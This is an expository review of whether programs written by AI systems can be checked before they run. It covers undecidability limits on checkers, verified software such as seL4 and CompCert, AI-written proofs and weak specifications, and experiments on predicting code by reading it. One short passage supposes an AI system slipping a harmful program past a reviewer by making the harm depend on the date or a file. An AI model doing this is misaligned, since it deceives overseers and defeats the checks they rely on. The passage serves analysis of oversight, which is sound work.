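If `D` outputs "permitted" well before the limit, `d` deletes the file in time and `D` is wrong. If `D` outputs "forbidden", `d` never deletes the file and `D` is wrong again. `D` can be right only if it outputs "permitted" so late that `d` has no time left to delete the file before the limit.

Suppose `D` takes *t* steps to judge `d`. On an ordinary computer, the theorem gives

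*c*(*t* + *ℓ*) ≥ *T* − *c*₀.

Here *c* is the slowdown from running `D` inside another program, *ℓ* is the length of the input to `D`, and *c*₀ is the few steps `d` needs to act on the answer. Since *ℓ* grows only with the number of digits in *T*, *t* must be at least roughly *T*/*c*. If the limit is a trillion steps and the slowdown is tenfold, `D` needs about 100 billion steps to judge `d`. But `d` can be short, because apart from the checker it contains, only the number *T* depends on the limit, and a trillion takes 40 bits to write.

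The argument is the halting proof with a time limit added. Pérez-Acle adapts it from the time-hierarchy theorem, a standard result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

He also built these programs for eight checkers and ran them with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong at every limit. Those seven included one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, one that refused everything and one that flipped a simulated coin. He wrote each program to defeat a particular checker, so the results illustrate the proof rather than add to the evidence for it.

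So in the worst case, checking a program in advance can't be much faster than running it in a sandbox up to the limit and blocking the forbidden operation if it occurs. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or answer "don't know". Most useful checkers do answer "don't know" on some programs, so the result doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't limit how fast a checker can be on average.

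Pérez-Acle combines this with the arithmetic of finite machines. If the limit is 2^*m* steps, an always-correct checker must take on the order of 2^*m* steps on some program with about *m* bits of code. That program runs the checker inside itself and may need more than *m* bits of memory, so the result does not quite prove that checking machines with *m* bits of memory takes that long.

A separate argument does cover memory. A checker that is right about every program using up to *m* bits must itself use more than *m* − *c* bits, where *c* depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise a program could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, all within *m* bits. Melo and colleagues write that establishing a property of one computer would take a *much* larger one, and that checking that result would take a larger one still. The memory argument shows only that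 the checker can't use much less memory than the programs it checks.

### What random programs do

The programs in these proofs are *adversarial*, each written to defeat a particular checker. To find out how often other programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple simulated machine that can copy and compare small numbers, add or subtract one, jump to another instruction, publish a value, stop or perform a forbidden operation. His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it hadn't performed the forbidden operation by then.

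Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and half of the unsafe programs at each length had performed the forbidden operation within two to six steps. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Longer programs needed longer tests. The 8-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed nearly a third of those with 24. No fixed number of steps is enough for all programs, because a program can count down from any number before it acts.

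Longer tests didn't help with every specification. He also tested whether each program published the same report whichever of two secrets it received. At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that complied. At the two limits he examined closely, 1,024 and 4,096 steps, each wrongly failed program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer when the test stopped.

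Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". This is convincing for his sample, except that he counted only programs whose eventual behavior he could establish, for instance because they stopped or returned to an earlier state. This avoids guessing but also excludes the programs most likely to be hard to predict.

### Which case generated programs resemble

He also says that the simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave. We can't learn this from random instruction sequences, because AI systems write programs to do a job. This makes the programs easier to predict in some ways and harder in others.

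Purposeful code tends to have descriptive names, standard patterns and loops that plainly end. CSER points out that programmers can also write code so that it is easier to check. But useful programs routinely wait before they do anything drastic. A program that deletes backups after 30 days may delete nothing for the first month, which is about 2.6 × 10^15 steps at a billion steps per second. The longest delay among the random unsafe programs was 123 steps. A short test would miss the deletion, although anyone reading the code would probably notice the 30-day rule.

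An AI system trying to get a harmful program past a reviewer would be closer to the adversarial case, but it would hardly need Pérez-Acle's construction. A program that runs a copy of its own checker looks suspicious, and it would be simpler to make the harmful behavior depend on the date or the contents of a particular file.

An intermediate case involves no intent to deceive. Suppose an AI system keeps submitting drafts until a checker passes one. The checker passes every good draft and 5% of the faulty ones. If a fifth of the drafts are faulty, about 1% of those that pass are faulty. But if the task is so hard that 99% of the drafts are faulty, about 83% of those that pass are faulty. These figures are invented, but they show how a checker that does well on ordinary programs can do badly on the ones that reach the reviewer.

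People's confidence in software comes mostly from experience. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, confident for all practical purposes that these aren't the troublesome cases. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. One can also ask whether it is justified for AI-generated programs, since most of the experience is with code that people wrote. The answer depends on what AI systems actually write, so computability theory can't provide it.

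The theory is more useful for judging what people claim about their tools. If a company says that its checker quickly and correctly decides whether any program is safe, a buyer can reject the claim without trying the product. But Rice's theorem doesn't help a buyer judge a claim that the checker catches 99% of the harmful programs customers receive, because testing that claim requires counting how many it catches.

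## Proving one program safe before it runs

A reviewer can still guarantee that the programs they accept are safe by accepting only those that come with a proof of safety, or whose form makes them easy to check, and refusing the rest. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reviewer can refuse a program without deciding whether it is safe.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

Pérez-Acle treats this as a question of which programs to admit. A gatekeeper must allow certain programs, perhaps because a business depends on them, and must refuse every program that breaks the rule. It may allow or refuse the remaining safe programs. His admission theorem states that a gatekeeper can meet these requirements and always reach a decision exactly when there is a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can be infinite, as in his example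 of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which anyone can recognise from their text.

Let *O* be the set of programs the gatekeeper must allow, *P* the set of all safe programs, and *A* the set of programs it admits. The gatekeeper succeeds if *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P* and *A* is decidable. If it may never reach a verdict on some programs, *A* need only be confirmable. A successful gatekeeper exists exactly when such a set does, because the programs it admits form such a set, and any procedure that decides or confirms membership in such a set can serve as the gatekeeper.

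This nearly restates the problem, but it shows that whether a gatekeeper is possible depends on how much it must allow. If it must allow every safe program, *A* has to equal *P*, and Rice's theorem applies again.

Every sound checker rejects infinitely many safe programs. If one rejected only finitely many, its developer could list those programs as exceptions. The checker would then accept every safe program and no unsafe ones, which the halting proof rules out.

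### A safe program that a checker refuses

This program reads a whole number and sometimes, apparently, deletes a file:

```python
import os

n = int(input())
if n * n % 4 == 2:
    os.remove("report.txt")
```

The program deletes the file only if the square of the number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which no square does. An even number has the form 2*k*, and its square, 4*k*², leaves a remainder of 0. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, and its square, 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, leaves a remainder of 1.

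The crudest sound checker rejects any program that contains a delete command, including this one. A checker that tracks ranges of values finds that the remainder lies between 0 and 3, which includes 2, so it also rejects the program. A checker that tracks odd and even numbers can rule out 2 when `n` is odd, but when `n` is even it can only narrow the remainder to 0 or 2, so it still rejects the program. A checker that tracks remainders after division by 4 accepts it.

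Even that checker rejects the same program with the condition `n * n % 8 == 5`, which is also never true. It uses the fact that a square leaves 0 or 1 after division by 4, but 5 also leaves 1, so it can't rule the condition out. Its author could make it track remainders after division by 8, but it would then do more work for every program it checks, and somebody could still write a similar condition with 16 that it couldn't rule out.

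All static analysis tools face this trade-off. A tool can instead report only the faults it has strong evidence for. Programmers often prefer this because they get fewer false alarms, but a program that passes may still have faults.

The share of programs a sound checker can decide depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions on a small simulated machine. For 98.2% of them, his sound methods determined whether the program performs a forbidden operation. For the rule that a published report must not depend on a secret, they decided only 42.6% of the programs whose true behaviour he could establish, though they gave no wrong answers for either rule.

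Refusals are also less of a problem than these percentages suggest, because the author can usually rewrite the program. For instance, removing the last two lines of the example leaves a program that behaves identically and passes all of these checkers. An AI system can do this rewriting with little effort, and it can safely try any number of times if the checker is sound, because a sound checker, unlike the one in the previous section's invented example, never passes a draft that breaks the rule it checks.

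### Checkers, proofs and restricted languages

Linux has used this approach for years in eBPF, a system that lets people load small programs into the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so a mistake there could crash the whole machine. Before a program runs, a verifier follows the possible paths through it and tracks which values each variable could hold. It rejects the program if any path might touch memory outside the permitted area, or if it can't establish that the program will finish. Programmers sometimes have to add a check they know is redundant before the verifier will accept their code. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the verifier admits a decidable list that omits some safe programs.

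*Proof-carrying code* requires a program's author to supply a proof that the program keeps the rule. The recipient runs a small tool that checks each step of the proof. This check is mechanical and always finishes, though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the proof still shows that the altered program keeps the rule. This suits generated programs because the reviewer doesn't have to know how the AI system found the proof or why it wrote the code as it did.

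A third approach is to use a *total language*, in which every program stops. Such languages typically let a function call itself only on something smaller. For example, a function that adds the digits of a number can handle the last digit and then call itself on the number formed by the others, because that number is smaller. The Goldbach program wouldn't qualify unless its author could name a quantity that shrinks on every round and can't shrink forever, which would amount to refuting the conjecture. They could still write a version that stops at some fixed even number.

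Total languages can't express everything, though. Suppose one could express its own interpreter, `run(p, x)`, which returns the number that program `p` returns on input `x`. Then it could also express

```text
d(p) = run(p, p) + 1
```

and `d(d)` would equal `run(d, d) + 1`, which is `d(d) + 1`. No number is one more than itself, so no total language contains its own interpreter. That hardly matters for renaming photos, but it does for programs that run plug-ins. Nor does stopping settle every other question about behaviour, as the earlier program that always returns 0 or 1 showed.

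### Two large proofs by people

For larger programs, people have to write at least part of the proof themselves, which used to take a great deal of work. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code meet a specification of its behaviour. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years.

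CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. It comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the source code requires. Leroy reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that the project contained 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. About 76% of the lines were proof and 14% were the compiler itself, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler.

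Both proofs rest on assumptions. Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) pointed out that a faulty compiler could undermine the guarantee for seL4, and showed that faulty compilers are common.

### What testers found in verified software

Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

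CompCert also had faults at first. One version compiled the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` so that it evaluated to false, although it is always true. This fault and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof didn't cover. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also left out a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. The developers had assumed that a later tool would catch values that were too large, and it did.

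The team found no faults in the part of CompCert that improves and transforms the code, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented such errors.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each keeps copies of data on several computers, which have to agree even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers found 16 faults by reading the code and disrupting network and disk operations.

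| Where the fault lay | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi removed its old saved copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tool could pass incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A test in Chapar checked a condition that was always true |

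The search lasted more than eight months and found no faults in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the machines agree. Mature unverified systems have many such faults. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no faults in its connecting code.

One of the 11 involved code generated from the verified part of Verdi. If one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could run out of stack memory and crash while executing that code. The proof had established what the code would compute, but not how much memory it would need.

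The other specification fault involved a feature of IronFleet that prevents the same request from taking effect twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't take the property they had proved to include this guarantee. So the proof was correct, but a user who expected each payment to go through only once could have been misled.

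We can't estimate how often verified software fails from sixteen faults in three systems. But these faults and the CompCert results both indicate that the places to check are the specification, the assumptions and the unverified surroundings.

### Proofs that AI systems write

AI systems have recently made proofs much easier to produce. Most of the evidence comes from tests in Lean, Dafny and Verus. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to find proofs automatically, and Verus is a similar verifier for Rust programs. In both, the specification of a function includes *preconditions*, which its inputs must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which its output must satisfy. The programmer usually has to help the verifier, for example by supplying a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every round of a loop.

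*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write verified programs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a harder set of 1,006 problems from programming competitions and allowed each model one attempt at each task. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a plain-English description for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid proof for only 13.82%. It produced all three from the description alone for 6.76%.

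By October, writing proofs was no longer the bottleneck. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the code and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The model proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the collection, in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean checked every proof, and the model couldn't alter the theorems it had to prove.

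Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, but the result doesn't seem to depend much on that product. They also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest published Verus proofs, and it solved 49. Those proofs had been public for months and might have been in its training data, whereas nobody had published Lean proofs of the theorems.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 overstates the progress, because Opus could revise its proofs after seeing the errors. When Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 do the same for up to ten rounds on a sample of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5%.

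The $1.20 figure also isn't comparable to the 20 person-years for seL4. The typical VeriContest program has 33 lines. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed features Verus doesn't support and discarded those that neither an AI agent nor an expert could verify in a short time, so every remaining problem already had a known proof. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of their result carries over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

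### Wrong and empty specifications

A tool that reports a program as verified may have proved very little about it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a standard set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether they stop, not whether they return the right answer.

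The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the models were following instructions. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate on its own, not the method. They also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement. That figure is less informative, because a postcondition can be good without such a reference.

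An empty specification is at least easy to notice. A weak one is harder. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and its specification is:

```text
requires: the list is not empty
ensures:  result >= 0
```

A function that always returns 0 meets this specification, so a verifier will correctly accept it, even though the answer for the list 5, 3, 7 should be 7.

Weak specifications seem to be more common than trivial ones when a model is actually trying to write a specification. *Re:Form* (2025) classified 115 failures in Dafny. In 60 the specification was too weak, in 51 the verifier couldn't complete the proof, and in only 4 the specification was trivial. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that ensures every program has a postcondition tied to a separate requirement. Even so, 11% to 15% of the programs it verified failed hidden tests, depending on the problem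 set. A faulty specification is the obvious explanation, but a fault in the tests or in the translation to Rust could have the same effect.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports the best result. Its system wrote specifications from plain-English descriptions, and they matched the intended meaning in 97.4% of cases. A language model that judged the specifications missed seven errors, and random testing caught two of them.

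A model that reads a faulty program before writing its specification may copy the program's mistake into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs together with the requirements and asked for specifications. Only about a quarter of the programs received one that was valid and clearly faithful to the requirement. When a specification wrongly allowed a faulty program to pass, this was usually because the model had followed the program's mistake, rather than because the specification was too weak. If the same AI system writes the program first and the specification afterwards, the proof may therefore show only that the program matches its own behaviour, mistakes included. It is safer to write the specification from the requirements before any code exists.

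### Is it enough to read the specification?

Advocates of verification sometimes argue that a reviewer who has a proof needs to read only the specification, because the tool has checked that the program meets it. The reasoning is sound, and it also lets the reviewer skip the proof, which has a median length of 94 lines in VeriContest.

But checking a specification instead of the code may not save reviewers much reading. The median VeriContest specification has 26 lines, compared with 33 for the code. seL4's most abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C. Neither is short enough to make review easy, and far fewer programmers can read formal logic than Python.

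Experts also make mistakes when they read specifications. Xie and colleagues had people review their specifications for completeness, then tested the specifications against outputs known to be wrong. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification never required a position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. The omission is easy to miss because a reader wouldn't think of −9 as a position.

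So a reviewer should test the specification as well as read it. They can check whether it accepts wrong answers. They can also break the program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification, which is how Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet. Neither method can prove that a specification captures what its author wanted, because that intention isn't written in a form a tool can check.

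The advocates' argument works best for a short rule that applies to many programs, such as "never deletes a file outside this folder". People can write such a rule once, examine it carefully and use it for years, which is roughly what the developers of eBPF do. A reviewer then doesn't have to study a new specification for every generated program. But the proof covers only that rule. A program proved to delete nothing can still overwrite a file with zeros or e-mail it to a stranger, unless another rule forbids this or the language provides no way to do it.

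## Experiments on predicting behaviour by reading code

Most generated programs come without a proof, so anyone deciding whether to run one usually has to rely on reading it. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such reading in two main ways. They give people a program with known faults and count how many faults those people find, or they give an AI model a program and an input and ask what the program will print.

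### Reading compared with testing

The results of the best-known experiment on people favoured reading. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 74 people to look for faults in four programs. Thirty-two were professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, with an average of ten years' experience, and 42 were advanced students at the University of Maryland. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. Some were the original programmers' mistakes, and the researchers planted others. One fault was in the database program, which used the letters ZZZ to mark the end of the input, so if a real record had the key ZZZ, the program ignored it and every record after it.

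Each person used three techniques, each on a different program:

- In *code reading*, they had the program's text and its specification but couldn't run it. They worked out what each small piece computed, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
- In *functional testing*, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its text.
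- In *structural testing*, they read the text to choose inputs that would execute every statement, ran the program, and only then compared the results with the specification.

The average number of faults each group found per program was:

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| 29 students (1982) | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
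| 13 students (1983) | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

The professionals did best by reading, although most of their experience was with functional testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.33 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. In the first student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both beat structural testing. In the second, the differences were not statistically significant. In a later experiment with inexperienced participants, reading was also as effective as testing, but functional testing took less effort.

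Basili and Selby's results suggest that running a program isn't the only way to learn what it does. Across all three techniques, the professionals found half the faults in a program. Reading did 16 percentage points better than the average of the two kinds of testing, which puts it at about 60%. The readers therefore missed about 40% of the faults, even with a written specification, a systematic technique and a few hours for each program. The programs had no comments, though, and Basili and Selby expected readers to do better with helpful ones.

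Readers were better than testers at finding interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers were better at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong path for some input. A reviewer who wants to know whether a program will ever reach a delete command is asking about control, where reading had no advantage.

Readers had a better idea than functional testers of how much they had missed. After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found. Readers' estimates correlated well with the actual share (0.79), while functional testers' estimates did not correlate with it at all. Basili (1997) recalled in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, a later review of this work, that readers correctly thought they had found about half the faults, while functional testers wrongly thought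 they had found nearly all of them. Even so, more than 90% of the participants believed afterwards that functional testing had worked best.

### Experience and second readers

Experience was only weakly related to the number of faults found. The most expert professionals, who averaged 15 years in the job, found 5.00 faults per program, compared with 4.18 for the intermediate group and 3.90 for the junior group. Across all participants, the correlation between years of experience and faults found was 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation. Experience was more closely related to speed.

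An experiment on security review had similar results. Researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how readily they reported code as vulnerable.

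A newer online experiment had 146 participants, most of them software developers, review code that failed to check its input properly. They were much more likely to notice the flaw when the code made a familiar kind of attack obvious. Prompting them to look again helped, but many still couldn't find the flaw in the version that didn't suggest a familiar attack. A reviewer of a generated program usually gets no such prompt, because nobody knows yet what is wrong with it.

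Basili's review has some data on the obvious remedy, adding a second reader. NASA's software laboratory made code reading part of its normal process after the 1985 results, but to the researchers' surprise the number of defects barely fell. They suspected that people read less carefully when they expected testing to catch their mistakes. In a further experiment that supported this, developers who couldn't test afterwards read more effectively. The laboratory then tried a process in which developers read the code and others did all the testing. On the first project, a system of about 40,000 lines, two developers read all the code, and the failure rate in later testing fell by 25%. Only 26% of the faults were found by both readers.

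We can use that overlap to estimate how many faults neither of them found. Suppose the two readers work independently and each finds any given fault with probability *p*. Of the faults that at least one of them finds, the share that both find is

*p*² / (1 − (1 − *p*)²) = *p* / (2 − *p*).

If two equally good readers work independently, and 26% of the faults found by at least one of them are found by both, then each reader's chance of finding a given fault, *p*, is about 0.41. Both readers miss (1 − *p*)², or about 34%, of the faults. The true share is probably higher, because some faults are hard for everyone, so two readers tend to miss the same ones. Basili took the low overlap as a sign that the developers weren't applying the technique well.

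### Predicting a program's output

In experiments, AI models usually have to predict what code will do, which tests foresight more directly than fault-finding does. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), an early standard test, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and a model has to work out what each returns for a given input. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 81% right when it wrote out its reasoning first.

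That is far behind current models, and the programs are much shorter than most that people need to review. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built a harder test from 371 programs in Python and C++, mostly solutions to programming-contest problems. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything. Here is the main part of one of the programs, rewritten with shorter names:

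```python
a = b = total = 0
for ch in s:
    if ch == "0":
        a, b = 1, a + b
    else:
        a, b = b, a + 1
    total += b
print(total)
```

For the input `00110`, it prints 9:

| Character read | a | b | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Anyone can do this with a pencil. The longer version of the question uses the same program, but the input is `01` repeated 501 times, so there are 1,002 rows to fill in, and one slip makes the answer wrong.

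A reader who understands the loop, however, can predict its result without following every step. After the first few characters, the first `01` adds 2 to the total, the second adds 4, the third adds 6, and so on. After *n* pairs, the total is 2 + 4 + … + 2*n* = *n*(*n* + 1). For 501 pairs this is 501 × 502 = 251,502, which is the right answer. Not every loop has a shortcut that anyone can find, as the Goldbach and Antihydra programs showed.

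Chen and colleagues asked four questions about each case. Two concerned the final output, for an input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. The others asked for the values of several variables during the longer run, once part of the way through a loop and once just after it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the models they tried:

| Question | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
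|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Values during the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Values after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

A model predicts a program's behaviour poorly when it answers almost immediately, and much better when it works through the steps.

Longer runs were harder to predict than shorter runs of the same program. In 528 of 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, the answer was right for the shorter run but wrong for the longer one. The reverse happened in 147. The longer input could also change which branches the program took and the length of the answer, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference.

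A small pilot study suggests that wrong predictions didn't always come from misunderstanding the code. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule describing how the loop behaved in each of 12 hard programs, such as a formula relating one round to the next. This raised its score from 24 to 26 out of 36 in one version of the test and made no difference in the other. Some of its answers stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in the arithmetic or in copying the input. With so few programs, the evidence is weak, but it fits the contest example, where an easy rule requires difficult bookkeeping.

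The researchers found that prediction errors didn't consistently rise with a program's *cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly the number of independent routes through it. So a reviewer can't safely assume that a prediction about a simple-looking program is right.

The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, and the other six model settings got none right. One routine may not be typical of library code, but this result shows that a score of 93% on short runs of contest programs doesn't carry over to all other code.

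Predicting a program's output also seems to be a somewhat separate skill from repairing the program. Meta trained a model called Code World Model partly on step-by-step records of Python programs running. Chen and colleagues report that in a smaller version of the model, adding these records raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on a test of fixing real software faults stayed at about 18%. A system may therefore be worse at predicting output than its repairs suggest, and vice versa.

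### Predicting whether a program stops

Although the halting problem is undecidable, AI models are good at predicting whether ordinary programs stop. *CWM* (2025), which introduced Meta's Code World Model, tested this on C programs translated into Python. With reasoning, both Code World Model and Alibaba's Qwen3 were right about 94% of the time.

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) used 2,328 tasks with the original C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). For each task, a model had to decide whether the program stops on every possible input, or output "unknown". If it decided that the program can run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the code, which a separate tool checked.

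The competition's scoring punishes overconfidence:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says the program always stops | +2 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with a valid path | +1 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with an invalid path | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly says it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says it always stops | −32 |

If a model assigns probability *q* to a program stopping, answering "stops" is worth 2*q* − 32(1 − *q*) points on average. This is positive only if *q* is above 32/34, or about 94%. Below that, the model should answer "unknown".

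OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the specialised tool that won the competition, scored higher. For these scores, Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program from each model and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. GPT-5's answers differed on only 3% of programs. The method helped weaker models far more, raising Qwen3's score from 225 to 2,895. Differing answers to the same question are therefore a useful warning that a reviewer can easily check for, although agreement is weaker evidence because a model can make the same mistake every time.

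The comparison with the tools isn't exact. The models weren't official entries, and they ran on different hardware with different limits.

None of this conflicts with the halting proof, because the models are allowed to answer "unknown" and can be wrong. Every program in the collection also comes with a known answer, so the test can't include the worst cases, such as Antihydra, whose behaviour nobody has established.

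The models were much worse at justifying their answers. When GPT-5 correctly decided that a program could run forever, the path it described passed the check only 41.4% of the time. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so most of the failures came from the content of the path. A reviewer who accepted only answers whose justification passed the check would reject more than half of GPT-5's correct warnings. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in *multi-threaded* programs, where several sequences of instructions run at once and can interleave in different orders.

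Models did better when they could describe the dangerous inputs instead of a path. Take this loop, where `x` and `y` are whole numbers:

```python
while x < 0:
    x = x + y * y
```

The loop runs forever exactly when `x` is negative and `y` is 0. For any other `y`, each round adds at least 1 to `x`, which eventually reaches 0. Sultan and colleagues chose 40 short programs with at most two unknown inputs and had people write down the exact condition under which each runs forever. One person did all 40, four others divided up a subset, and their answers agreed wherever their programs overlapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time, and 77% of the time on 40 further programs whose conditions involved products or squares. Some of its wrong answers correctly gave inputs that cause an endless loop but missed others. Such an answer would still help someone looking for a fault,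 but not someone who wants to know that a given input is safe.

### Old defects in widely read code

In 2026, AI systems began finding large numbers of defects that people had missed for years. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic described many as "ten or twenty years old". The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video.

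The evidence is stronger for some of these flaws than for others. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw in their system, which is good evidence that it was real. Anthropic's technical post covers only some of the flaws that already had patches. This is a sensible way to avoid helping attackers, but when the announcement was made, outsiders had to take the company's word for most of the total. Only about 50 organisations had access to the model at first, so few people could repeat the work.

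A flaw survived for 27 years in OpenBSD and another for 16 years in FFmpeg, even though both projects are open source and anyone could have read the code. Nobody knows how many people read those lines, or how carefully. Still, it would be hard to argue that a single reviewer with one afternoon will do better on a generated program of similar difficulty.

The same reports are good news for reviewers, who can now ask a machine to look for faults that generations of programmers missed. It is less clear how much of this the machine does by reading alone. Mythos Preview also developed working demonstrations of many flaws, which normally involves running the software, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' test could only read. Doing both is more useful to a reviewer, because a demonstration separates a real fault from a plausible false alarm.

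We also can't calculate a detection rate from a count of discoveries. Basili and Selby knew of 34 faults, so they could calculate what share people found, but nobody knows how many faults remain in the world's operating systems and browsers. A model that has found thousands of faults may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

### From experiments to real reviews

The most obvious difference between these experiments and ordinary work is the size of the programs. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, whether reading or testing, which is roughly 80 lines an hour. At that pace, reading 2,000 lines of generated code would take 25 hours, and the reader might still miss 40% of the faults. Nobody has shown that readers would find 60% of the faults in larger programs, where a fault can depend on lines thousands of lines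 apart.

Unlike most reviewers, the participants also knew there were faults to find and had a specification to compare the program with. A person reviewing a generated program may have only the request they typed, and the program may be correct. Experimenters can score people only on known faults, so the results apply mainly to familiar kinds of mistake. Faults written to mislead a reader are harder to find.

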